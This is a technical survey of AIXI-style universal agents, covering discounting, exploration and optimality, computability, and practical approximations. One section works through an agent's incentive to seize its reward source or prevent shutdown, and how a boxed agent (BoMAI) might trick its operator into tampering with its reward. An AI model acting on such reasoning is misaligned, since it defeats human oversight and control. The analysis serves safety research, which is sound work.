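- If the 10 is available now, it is worth 10/1 = 10, and the 15 is worth 15/2 = 7.5. The agent takes the 10.
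- Seen from ten steps earlier, the 10 is worth 10/11 = 0.91, and the 15 is worth 15/12 = 1.25. The agent plans to wait for the 15.

The two are level when the 10 is one step away, so the agent abandons its plan at the last moment.

Lattimore and Hutter (extended version, 2014) identify exactly which discount functions avoid this. They give the agent a separate list of weights at each age, and call the lists time consistent if no environment ever gives the agent a reason to change its plan. They prove that the lists are time consistent exactly when each later list is a constant multiple of the first over the remaining steps.

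If the weights at different ages are proportional, the agent's plans stay consistent, because multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change which plan is best. Conversely, an environment could offer only a choice between one reward at step 50 and another at step 60, with sizes that make the agent indifferent at age 1. If the ratio of the two weights were different at age 40, the agent would then strictly prefer one of the rewards, and a slight change in their sizes could make it prefer the other at age 1. Consistency therefore requires the ratio to stay the same for every pair of steps.

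If the weights depend only on delay, they must be geometric to be consistent, meaning that each extra step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. The economist Robert Strotz proved this in the 1950s. The quadratic weights are consistent without being geometric because each is tied to a fixed date. With these weights, an agent of age 1 takes 10 now over 15 at the next step, while an agent of age 11 waits for the 15. The agent of age 1 would also plan to wait when it reaches step 11, so the two agree about that choice.

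Small inconsistencies do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss from changing plans, measured by the agent's first list of weights, is bounded by the total change in the weights over the period that matters. Rounding errors in a geometric discount are therefore harmless, as is cutting off a consistent discount at a distant enough step. Some practical evidence also suggests that consistency helps. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning method for general discounting that reaches high returns faster than an earlier method that ignores inconsistency.

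### An agent that knows it will change its mind

An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Each player chooses the action at one step and ranks the outcomes by its own weights. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, its self at step 2 chooses between a reward of 3 then and a reward of 1 followed by 3 at step 3.

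The first self gives the three steps weights 2, 1 and 2, so it values the rewards 1, 1, 3 at 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 and stopping at 8. The second self gives steps 2 and 3 weights 3 and 1. It values an immediate reward of 3 at 9, and a reward of 1 followed by 3 at 3 + 3 = 6, so it takes the immediate 3. That leaves the first self with 2 + 3 = 5. Knowing this, the first self stops and gets 8. It would give up as much as 1 unit of value for a way to bind the second self to the sequence 1, 1, 3.

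A policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium if no self, at any point in the game, can gain by deviating alone. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists under mild conditions, but there may be several. The agent with a two-step window and a button has exactly two. It is willing to press at odd steps in one and at even steps in the other. If the next self will press, the agent does better to wait. If the next self won't, any later press falls outside the window, so the agent should press now. The first equilibrium yields 1/2 and the second 2/3. Both are better than waiting forever, but the theory does not explain how a series of selves would settle on one of them. The agent also has to know all its future weights. Lattimore and Hutter see the lack of a unique equilibrium as another reason to use consistent weights from the start.

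### When average and discounted reward agree

Discounting would seem less arbitrary if, in the long run, it gave the same result as a plain average. Hutter proves that, for a single stream of rewards, if the average reward from step 1 to step t and the discounted value V(t) both have limits as t grows, those limits are equal. This holds for any bounded rewards and any discount weights that never increase.

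If the agent's horizon grows at least in proportion to its age, the discounted value converges whenever the average reward does. The converse holds if the horizon grows at most in proportion to age. Quadratic discount weights meet both conditions, so under them either both quantities converge or neither does.

Suppose the rewards are a single 1, then two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average reward tends to 1/2. With geometric discounting, the agent's horizon eventually fits inside a single run, so its value keeps swinging between almost 0 and almost 1. With quadratic discounting, the horizon covers more and more runs, and the value tends to 1/2.

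The theorem compares two scores for the same rewards, but it does not imply that the same policy maximises both. Suppose an agent with quadratic discounting must choose at step 1 between a reward of 1 now with nothing afterwards, and nothing now with 0.9 at every later step. Step 1 carries half of the total weight, so the first option is worth 0.5 and the second 0.45. The agent takes the single reward and ends up with a long-run average of 0 instead of 0.9.

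### Predicting over a growing horizon

An agent that plans further ahead must also predict further ahead. In item 5f, Hutter notes that M's predictions converge even for an unlimited horizon, but sometimes slowly. He expects reasonably fast convergence if the horizon grows slowly, and asks for a proof.

With a fixed horizon, M's total forecasting error remains bounded. If a k-bit program generates the sequence, M's total error in predicting one symbol at a time is at most k ln 2. A forecast of the next h symbols is wrong if any of them is wrong, and each symbol belongs to h such forecasts, so the errors of all the forecasts sum to at most h × k ln 2, or about 32,000 for k = 100 and h = 459. When the horizon grows without limit, so does the number of forecasts that include a given symbol, and this argument no longer gives a finite bound.

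M can converge very slowly, because its error at step s is at least about 2^(−K(s)). With quadratic weights, the 99% horizon at age t covers the steps from t to 100t, so it always includes a power of 100, say 100^j. A program for 100^j needs to specify little more than j, so the probability of an error somewhere within the horizon is at least about 1/j, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Since j is roughly the logarithm of t, this lower bound halves only when the agent's age is squared. However, an error of this size need not change any decision, and Hutter may have had slower-growing horizons in mind.

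Like the bounds on selected bits, these do not cover the actions the agent rejects. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a class of "uniform" environments, in which the prediction errors for rejected actions stay within a constant multiple of those for the actions taken. It outlines a convergence result for this class, but only for a bounded horizon, and notes that some relevant environments are not uniform. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from geometric discounting to other consistent weights, but only if they shrink faster than a geometric sequence, which also keeps the horizon bounded.

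### Which weights are right?

Time consistency is a solved problem, but the solution hardly narrows the choice of weights. An agent can use any list of weights with a finite sum and be time-consistent, as long as it keeps to that list.

Hutter recommends quadratic weights because they need no arbitrary time scale such as m or 1/(1 − γ). He adds that people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have lived. The example of the agent that gave up 0.9 forever is a serious objection. Quadratic weights make an agent most short-sighted when it is young and least able to judge its choices, which is dangerous if some of those choices are irreversible. Starting its clock at step 1,000 would put only 0.1% of the weight on the first action, but 1,000 is itself an arbitrary time scale. How far ahead the agent looks also depends on how much it can do in each step. Hutter points out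 that an agent with only two possible actions could still do everything by encoding complex actions as several simple ones. If each decision took ten steps, a horizon of 459 steps would cover only about 46 decisions.

One way to justify a discount is to treat it as the agent's chance of surviving to collect the reward. Geometric weights correspond to a constant risk of death, which is 1% per step at γ = 0.99. Quadratic weights correspond to a risk of 2/(t + 2) at step t, which falls with age. The choice of weights then becomes a factual question about how long the agent will run, but this approach gives no answer for an agent that never dies.

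Shane Legg and Hutter proposed dropping the discount function and considering only environments in which total reward is finite. Any preference for early rewards is then part of the environment. This is elegant and allows more complicated preferences over time, but Lattimore and Hutter point out that a discount function gives the designer direct control over how short-sighted the agent is.

### Long plans and control

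Controlling how far ahead the agent looks matters for safety. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.5 per step by doing its job. It could instead spend n steps earning nothing while it takes over the source of its reward, then earn 1 per step from then on. The takeover has value Γ(t + n)/Γ(t), the fraction of the weight that remains after n steps, so the agent gains if this fraction is more than one half. With geometric weights at 0.99, it gains from any takeover that needs at most 68 steps. With quadratic weights, it gains from any takeover that needs fewer steps than its age, so an agent a million steps old would gain even if the takeover took almost a million steps.

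If being switched off means no more reward, even an agent with a short horizon has a reason to prevent it, because it would lose everything it still values, however it weights future rewards. A short horizon only limits how much time the agent is willing to spend on prevention, so it gives no protection if the agent can take control quickly.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to remove the incentive altogether with a design they call Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. The agent maximises only the reward of the current episode, which has a time limit. Opening the door ends the episode at once, with a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. The agent's actions can therefore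 affect the outside world only after all the rewards it is trying to maximise have been settled, so power outside the room is of no use to it.

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that this agent is time inconsistent. It gives the second episode no weight during the first, but full weight once the second begins. This inconsistency is useful here because the agent has no reason to use one episode to gain power for the next. A moving window would not have this effect, since it always includes future steps that the agent has reason to control.

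Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument. The agent has to learn what its reward is, and its experience fits equally well with the reward being what the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. Someone could alter that number after the door opens, so an agent that believed the number was its reward might trick the operator into setting off such a change after leaving.

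Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a prior that penalises memory used during an episode. Each model of the world has unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during an episode, and its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model in which the outside world is frozen while the door is shut should need fewer cells than one that also simulates events outside. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

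The proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that every sufficiently accurate but harmful model needs more memory than the true one. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Cohen and colleagues support it with the finding that, among the better agents on a public leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of the environment. They present this as a proof of concept, and it is only loosely related to the comparison between harmful and true models that the proof requires. A stronger penalty on memory use also lowers the prior weight of the true model if that model needs many cells, so the agent needs more evidence to find it.

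To learn safely, the agent sometimes lets a human mentor choose the actions for a whole episode. The probability of this is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn, capped at 1. It falls to zero because there is only a finite amount to learn. In the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better, but they do not prove this.

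Like AIXI, the agent needs far too much computation to run, since it has to consider models of the whole world. The safety theorem does not establish when the agent will start relying on the harmless models, so it does not cover the early episodes. An agent rewarded for answers that satisfy the operator also has an incentive to be convincing, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a safe failure, because people can discover the error, learn from it and ask the agent to criticise its next proposal. That is reasonable when people can check a proposal before acting on it, but much less so when its faults appear only after they have carried it out.

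## What can optimality mean for an agent that must explore?

An agent must choose between two doors and can never come back. Behind one door it will earn a reward of 1 at every later step, and behind the other it will earn 0. The good door is on the left in world A and on the right in world B, and nothing the agent can observe before choosing distinguishes the two worlds. An agent that knows which world it is in always earns 1 per step. An agent that doesn't know, and goes left with probability p, has an expected reward per step of p in world A and 1 − p in world B, so even with unlimited computing power its expected reward is at most 1/2 in at least one of them.

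So no agent can match an informed one everywhere. Item 5a is the question of what to demand instead, which Hutter called the least defined of the questions about AIXI's optimality. He thought the main difficulty was finding a definition that is strong enough to be interesting but that some agent can still satisfy.

### Definitions that ask too little or too much

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and his 2009 paper cites this result as support for AIXI's universal optimality. Leike and Hutter later showed that when the class of environments contains all computable ones, every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing.

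To see why, suppose someone claims that a busier policy beats doing nothing. There is some history after which the busy policy presses a button and the idle one does not. One computable environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent leaves the button alone and 0 forever if the agent presses it. The busy policy does worse there, so the claim is false. The same construction shows that no policy beats any other, even if neither is computable, because the environment only needs to contain one finite history and one action.

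AIXI is also optimal by construction relative to its own prior, but that prior, and so this kind of optimality, depends on the reference machine. Suppose AIXI goes left first when defined with one machine. Another universal mixture can put 99% of its weight on an environment where going left first leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Measured by that mixture, this AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

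Item 6c asks for axioms that characterise AIXI, which might give its prior-relative optimality a firmer basis. Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2011 that an agent with complete and rational preferences acts as if it had a probabilistic model of its environment. This result supports maximising expected reward, but an agent with a dogmatic prior also has such a model. Axioms for AIXI would also have to single out a prior, which brings back the problem of the natural machine.

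The dogmatic prior also gives a partly negative answer to item 4l, whether AIXI predicts sequences as well as M does. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. A policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong earns 1/3 per bit on average. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI follows this policy under a prior that is dogmatic about it, although random guessing would average 1/2. The predictions do not affect the sequence, but this is not built into AIXI's prior.

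AIXI succeeds if it maximizes only the next reward. When the policy is about to make a mistake, the agent expects almost no reward from following it, so it can deviate with almost no expected loss. With a longer horizon, the answer to item 4l depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

Self-optimisation is a much stronger property than Pareto optimality. A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if its value approaches the best possible value in each of them along every history, including histories that its own actions would never produce. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, then the Bayesian agent for that class is too. This is the kind of relative result sought in item 5c, but it does not show that AIXI is self-optimising, because no policy is self-optimising in the class of all computable environments.

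Item 5b concerns smaller classes, and the best result there is for ergodic Markov decision processes. In these, the next observation and reward depend only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get back to any state, so no punishment lasts forever. Leike and Hutter note that if the effective horizon grows without limit, the Bayesian agent's value approaches the optimum in every such process. In broader classes, or with a bounded horizon, a bad prior can still keep the agent pulling the same inferior lever on a slot machine. Outside the ergodic class, the answers to item 5b are therefore mostly negative unless the prior is restricted.

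### Optimal in the long run

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proposed two definitions that seemed more promising. Both use the gap, at each step, between the best value still achievable in the true environment and the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero in every environment of the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over all steps so far does. A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of time they take up tends to zero.

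Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some of them. No other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior succeeds either. Lattimore and Hutter found a non-Bayesian agent that does, so the answer to item 5c is yes for self-optimisation and no for weak asymptotic optimality.

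Their proof that strong optimality is impossible uses an agent with two actions. In the first environment, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. With geometric discounting at 0.99, the next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the remaining weight, so an agent that is about to play down 29 times in a row is at least 1/8 below the best value. A strongly optimal agent must therefore stop doing this after some step T. The second environment is the same except that 29 downs in a row after step T unlock a reward of 1 for every later down. The agent behaves exactly as it did in the first environment, so it never discovers this reward. Its value is at most 1/2, when it could have been about 3/4.

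Weak optimality allows an agent to keep testing such possibilities if the tests become rare, but an agent that looks too far ahead may have to test for too long. With the quadratic discount weights that Hutter recommends, the effective horizon is proportional to the agent's age. To rule out a hidden reward, an agent of age t may have to explore until age 2t, by which time it has spent half its life on that one test. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal with these weights, because the agent's average value stays too low if it explores like this infinitely often, and it can miss a better reward forever if it does not.

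With geometric weights, they construct an agent that succeeds in all deterministic computable environments. It lists the environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step n, it also has a 1/n probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts log n steps. With natural logarithms, this gives on average about 14 bursts and 95 exploratory steps in the first million steps.

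The bursts have to get longer because a single unusual action may reveal nothing. If the agent's model is seriously wrong, some sequence of actions within the effective horizon will expose the error, and coin flips will eventually produce that sequence. But for a horizon of 459 steps, the bursts are long enough only after about 10^199 steps.

Other agents choose their experiments more deliberately. BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis, normally acts as a Bayesian but sometimes spends a period trying to learn as much as possible about its environment. The agent in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), by Sunehag and Hutter, acts on the most favourable hypothesis consistent with its experience. In a finite class of deterministic environments, it can rule out at least one hypothesis whenever it gets much less reward than it expected. With 100 environments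 and a horizon of 459 steps, the agent can be far from optimal on at most about 46,000 steps. This bound does not extend to the class of all computable environments, which is infinite.

### What randomness adds

The 2011 proof against strong optimality assumes a deterministic policy. *A Model-Free Universal AI* restates the result with this restriction and adds that a deterministic policy cannot even guarantee a gap that stays below 1/4 in the limit. For a deterministic agent in a given environment, T is a fixed number, so the second environment can be built with its reward hidden just after T. There is no such T for a randomized agent that always keeps some chance of exploring again.

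Suppose an agent plays down at each step t independently with probability 1/ln t. At step one million, the probability is about 7%, and the probability of three downs in a row is about 1 in 2,600. Both tend to zero, so the expected loss over any fixed horizon does too. But they fall so slowly that runs of three downs will occur infinitely often, as will runs of 29. The agent will therefore find the hidden reward with probability one, though no designer can fix in advance when this will happen.

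A fixed schedule is not enough in general, though. Suppose that exploring pays off only at steps 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, where each number is the square of the one before. The probability of exploring halves from each of these steps to the next. After step 65,536, the chance that the agent explores at any of the remaining steps that pay off is at most 9%. To be strongly optimal, the agent has to explore when there is something to learn.

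Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between treatments, bases exploration on the agent's beliefs. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies the following version.

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the agent's current beliefs.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
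3. Update the beliefs and repeat.

A Bayesian agent weighs all hypotheses together, so a 99% belief in a threat can permanently outweigh a 1% belief in an opportunity. A Thompson sampling agent acts on the opportunity about 1% of the time, so it eventually discovers the opportunity if it is real. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between this agent's value and the optimal value tends to zero, which they call asymptotic optimality in mean. The proof relies on the agent's belief in the true environment not tending to zero. The agent therefore keeps trying the best policy for that environment, and any other environment that keeps substantial weight must predict the same results as the true one.

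Optimality in mean allows infinitely many mistakes if their probability tends to zero. It neither implies weak optimality nor follows from it. For example, an agent that is certain to make a mistake at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can be weakly optimal, but it is not optimal in mean.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent follows each policy it draws for a whole horizon. Leike and colleagues describe an environment where staying put gives a reward of 1/2 and a detour gives nothing unless a hidden path has opened at its end. The path could open at any time, so the agent has to keep checking. Halfway along the detour it would do better to turn back, but it continues with the policy it has drawn. This happens infinitely often, and each time the agent's value is at least (γ − γ²)/2 below the optimum, where γ is the discount factor.

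They left open whether any random policy could be strongly optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter, shows that one can be, for agents with a bounded horizon. Their "inquisitive" agent considers exploratory plans of every length and is more likely to follow those it expects to learn more from. It reconsiders at each step, so it never commits to a long detour. As with BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, exploration dies out because there is only a finite amount to learn. An agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely environments, for example, can expect to gain at most ten bits of information about which one it is in. However, the probability of exploring rises again if a rare opportunity offers a lot of information.

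The agents make different assumptions about the environment and the discount weights:

| Agent | Environments | Effective horizon | Type of optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bursts | Deterministic and computable | Bounded (geometric weights) | Weak |
| BayesExp | Computable, including random ones | Grows more slowly than age | Weak |
| Thompson sampling | Any countable class that contains the true one | No restriction | In mean |
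| Inquisitive agent | Computable, including random ones | Bounded | Strong |

The inquisitive agent overcomes the obstacle that Lattimore and Hutter found in 2011, so strong asymptotic optimality is possible. None of these guarantees for infinite classes specifies how long the agent will take to approach optimality. Leike and colleagues think that general convergence rates are probably impossible for classes this large.

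Exploring can also lose an agent more discounted reward than it gains. Leike and colleagues give an example with one reliable lever and many unreliable ones. Suppose the reliable lever always gives a reward of 0.995, and one of 100 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.99 stays with the reliable lever and loses half a unit of reward in 100 steps compared with an informed agent. Thompson sampling searches for the perfect lever and loses about 50, even if it abandons each bad lever after one pull. Over an infinite future, the search gains more undiscounted reward than it loses, but under the agent's discounting the loss is greater than the gain.

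### Regret and the need for recovery

Regret directly measures the reward an agent loses because it has to learn. It is the best policy's expected undiscounted reward over the first m steps minus the agent's. If regret grows more slowly than m, the average loss per step tends to zero. In the two-door example, every agent has regret of about m/2 in at least one world, so no agent can achieve sublinear regret in every environment.

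Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can recover. Suppose the agent follows the worst possible policy for t − 1 steps and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if, as t grows, the agent's value from step t onward approaches what it would have been had the agent followed the best policy from the start. They prove that in such an environment, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret if the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

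Geometric discounting meets the conditions on the weights, but it makes recoverability hard to satisfy. If recovering from a mistake always takes 100 steps, those steps remain a substantial loss for an agent with a fixed horizon, but become negligible for one whose horizon grows. Quadratic weights make the horizon grow too fast, so the agent may spend a fixed share of its life exploring. Leike and colleagues suggest weights of e^(−√t)/√t as a compromise. These weights give a 99% horizon of about 940 steps at age 10,000 and 9,200 at age one million, so the horizon keeps growing but shrinks relative to the agent's age.

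Low regret does not imply asymptotic optimality. An agent that knows which of two levers gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0 could still pull the wrong one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It would lose only 20 units of reward in a million steps, but its value would fall short of the optimum by at least 1 − γ at each of those steps.

The two-door example also bears on item 6a, whether the theory of expert advice could lead to a rival of AIXI. The guarantee for predictors relies on seeing afterwards how each expert would have done. Suppose one expert recommends the left door and another the right. The agent sees only what happens behind the door it chose, and it can't follow the other expert's advice later. In one of the two worlds, its regret relative to the better expert is at least about m/2. A direct counterpart of the guarantee is therefore impossible in unrestricted environments. Hutter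 expected a negative answer to 6a, but this argument leaves room for a rival that assumes recoverable environments or is compared with the experts by a weaker standard.

### Learning speed, intelligence and posterior weights

Three other questions about AIXI's performance are less settled. One, item 5g, is how fast AIXI learns compared with standard algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Theorems that give no rates are not enough to answer this. *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes a universal agent that, like Q-learning, learns action values directly, but its guarantee is also asymptotic.

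Item 5d is to prove that AIXI is creative, draws analogies, plans and so on. Planning is part of AIXI's formula, and some theorems cover learning. For example, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, although its estimates for other policies may not. Creativity and analogy must be defined before anyone can prove theorems about them, so this part of the item remains open.

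Item 5h is about treating the present as a new starting point, so that after a history h, the weight of an environment ν would be close to 2^(−K(ν | h)), where K(ν | h) is the length of ν's shortest description given h. This property fails in general, because if h refutes ν, the weight of ν drops to zero, although ν still has a description of finite length. Hutter had hoped for the property because he thought it could greatly strengthen the existing value bounds, which are too weak to be useful. He suggested that some version might hold if one groups essentially equal environments together, and left this open.

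### Why exploring everything is dangerous

All the asymptotic definitions compare the agent's performance with the best it can still achieve from its current position. An agent behind the wrong door earns 0 whatever it does, so all its actions are equally good and it counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this in 2011 and thought it was unavoidable. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case it leads to high reward.

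Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.6 per step by doing its job. It can also press a red button at any time, but this would destroy it and leave it with a reward of 0 forever. A second world is the same except that pressing the button gives a reward of 1 per step forever.

1. The two worlds look identical until the agent presses the button, so it is equally likely to leave the button alone forever in both.
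2. If that probability were above zero, the agent in the second world might end up about 0.4 below the best possible value and stay there.
3. Asymptotic optimality in the second world rules this out. The probability is therefore zero, and in the first world the agent is certain to destroy itself eventually.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2021) concludes that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments will with probability one be either destroyed or incapacitated. Roughly speaking, an incapacitated agent survives only because it has lost the ability to cause its own destruction. The result holds for strong and weak asymptotic optimality and for asymptotic optimality in mean.

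The theorem does not specify a time, so such an agent could run safely for a very long time. A designer could also avoid the conclusion by leaving the second world out of the class, but would then have to know in advance which buttons are dangerous. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can undo every mistake. That assumption is reasonable for an agent playing a video game that restarts, but not for one that can damage itself or the people around it.

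AIXI's failure to explore is an advantage here. If it assigns the treasure a probability of 1%, pressing the button is worth 0.01 and working is worth 0.6, so it never presses. But the same caution makes it obey the empty threat in the dogmatic prior. Whether the caution helps or harms AIXI depends on whether its prior is right about the things it has never tried.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter propose another approach in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a chosen level. It judges each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and picks the policy with the best worst case.

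For example, suppose that under a model with probability 90%, pressing a blue button gives a reward of 1 forever, and under another with probability 8%, it gives 0 forever. The agent's job gives 0.6 for certain. An ordinary Bayesian agent presses the button, because the expected value of pressing is at least 0.9. A pessimistic agent that considers 95% of the probability includes both models, so its worst case for pressing is 0 and it keeps working. If it considered only 80%, it would include only the favourable model and would press the button.

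Cohen and Hutter prove that, given an assumption about the class of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will with high probability never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. The designers choose the acceptable probability of failure but don't need to list the dangerous events. For any such event, some model agrees with all the data so far and predicts no reward once the event has occurred. An agent that takes this model into account has a reason to avoid the event. The same kind of prediction stops an agent with the dogmatic prior from learning, but here it protects against irreversible mistakes.

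Such an agent would learn little alone, so it sometimes hands control to a mentor, as BoMAI does, but for only one step at a time. The mentor can be a human or an existing policy that people trust. Here too, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, since there may be much better policies that neither the agent nor the mentor ever tries.

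The mentor has to supply both safety and competence. The theorem does not rule out the mentor walking into a trap, and once the mentor has caused a kind of event, that event is no longer unprecedented and the agent may cause it too. The mentor also has to be available whenever the agent asks, which may be often at first. The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid a new kind of accident will also avoid a new kind of medical treatment until the mentor has tried it.

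## Can a computable agent be optimal?

The agents in the exploration theorems have unlimited computing time, and most of them could never run on a real machine. How closely a program can imitate such an agent depends on how far from computable the agent is, which logicians measure on a scale called the arithmetical hierarchy.

### How incomputable AIXI is

Level 1 of the scale contains everything a program can compute. Level 2 contains everything a program could compute with an oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether any ordinary program halts. At level 3, the oracle can also report whether the programs of level 2 halt, and so on. Level 2 is the same as limit-computable, so it contains everything for which some ordinary program's guesses are sure to settle on the right answer, and nothing else.

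Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an ideal agent must be limit-computable to guide practical research. They show that discounted AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an infinite future, is not always limit-computable.

Exact ties can keep the agent's choice from ever settling. An agent that accepts a small loss can avoid this by keeping its current choice unless another action's estimate is ahead by more than a fixed margin. If the estimates converge, the agent eventually stops switching, and its final choice is nearly as good as the best one.

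Environments that stop producing output cause a more serious problem. Hutter's original formula counts the rewards in a history only if that history continues forever. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and then ends the world, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues with no further rewards. An agent using this formula presses the second button. To evaluate such choices, a program has to estimate the probability that the environment never stops. More computing time raises its estimate of the probability of reaching any given step, but looking at later steps lowers its estimate that the environment never stops.

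Leike and Hutter's alternative formula counts each reward when it arrives. Rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead never lowers the total. The new agent presses the first button. For any fixed margin, some limit-computable policy achieves a value within that margin of the new agent's value. The table gives an upper bound on the level each agent requires.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a fixed margin |
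|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never stops | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with discounting, original formula | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with discounting, new formula | 3 | 2 |

The margin is a mild concession, since it can shrink to zero over the agent's life at any computable rate.

These are upper bounds, and the known lower bounds are weaker. AIXI is incomputable on every universal machine, but most of the stronger results hold only for specially constructed machines or environments. In one such environment, the agent sees the number of a program and chooses between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1/2 for the rest of the agent's life. Option B gives a reward of 1 for the rest of its life if the program halts, and otherwise the environment produces nothing more. The values of the two options always differ by at least 1/8, so an agent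 within 1/9 of the optimum must choose B exactly when the program halts, which no computable agent can do.

Wyeth lists several gaps in these bounds:

- Nobody knows AIXI's exact level, or whether AIXI is as hard as the hardest problems of any level.
- The exact level of the versions within a fixed margin is also unknown.
- If one environment in the mixture is hard to predict, it is unclear whether the mixture must be at least as hard.
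- Leike's extension of the hierarchy to real-valued quantities has a small technical mismatch with the usual definitions.

A limit-computable agent can achieve a form of long-run optimality. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), also by Leike and Hutter, adapts BayesExp to give a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal. But as with a limit-computable predictor, the agent has to act on a guess that may still change.

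### Why no program succeeds everywhere

Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Suppose the policy chooses between up and down. An environment can run the policy's program to compute its next action, then give a reward of 1 only for the other action. The policy earns 0 at every step, while an agent that knows the environment earns 1.

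This is Putnam's argument with rewards instead of predictions. It fails against an incomputable agent because the environment would also be incomputable, and so outside the class.

Lattimore and Hutter noted that their proof does not rule out an optimal program that flips coins, but a small change to the environment does. If the probabilities of the agent's actions are computable, the environment can calculate them to within 1% and reward only the action with the lower estimated probability. The agent then earns at most 0.51 per step on average, while an informed agent still earns 1.

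The environment consists of the agent's own program and a few extra instructions, so an agent that does well in every environment of up to n bits must be about n bits long or longer. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) asks whether practical versions of AIXI have been so weak because nobody has found the right way to put the theory into practice, or because of deeper limits. He finds fundamental constraints on any attempt to build very general algorithms.

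A designer can respond by comparing the agent only with rivals of limited size, or by restricting the environments.

### The best agent of limited size

In each cycle, Hutter's agent AIXItl runs all programs of at most l bits for at most t steps each and takes the action of the program with the highest provable lower bound on its value, as Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) explain in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*.

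There are about 2^l such programs, so running them takes about t × 2^l steps per cycle. Even for l = 100, which is only about 12 characters of text, this is about 10^30 × t steps. A computer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need about 40,000 years to run every program for a single step.

The requirement for proof can exclude good programs. Suppose a program has a value of 0.9 but can only be proved to have a value of at least 0.2. AIXItl will prefer a program with a provable value of 0.3. AIXItl also measures value by the universal prior, so a dogmatic prior would mislead it as it misleads AIXI. AIXItl gives a precise meaning to "best within these limits", but it is no more practical than AIXI for programs of any useful size.

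### Context trees and sampled futures

Veness and colleagues instead restrict the environments. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, was the first approximation of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run on more than tiny problems.

The agent models its environment with context trees, which predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits. A simple tree might use one probability after a 1, another after 00 and a third after 10. If a context has been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1). This is Carnap's rule with both constants equal to 1/2. The agent mixes all trees up to a chosen depth and gives smaller trees more weight. The context tree weighting algorithm computes this mixture exactly, in time proportional to the depth.

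To plan, the agent samples possible futures from the mixture. In a version of Pacman, it has four actions and may receive any of 65,536 observations, so there are about 5 × 10^21 possible futures four steps ahead, not counting rewards. The agent samples 500 of them. It gives more samples to actions that have done well so far, and some to actions it has rarely tried.

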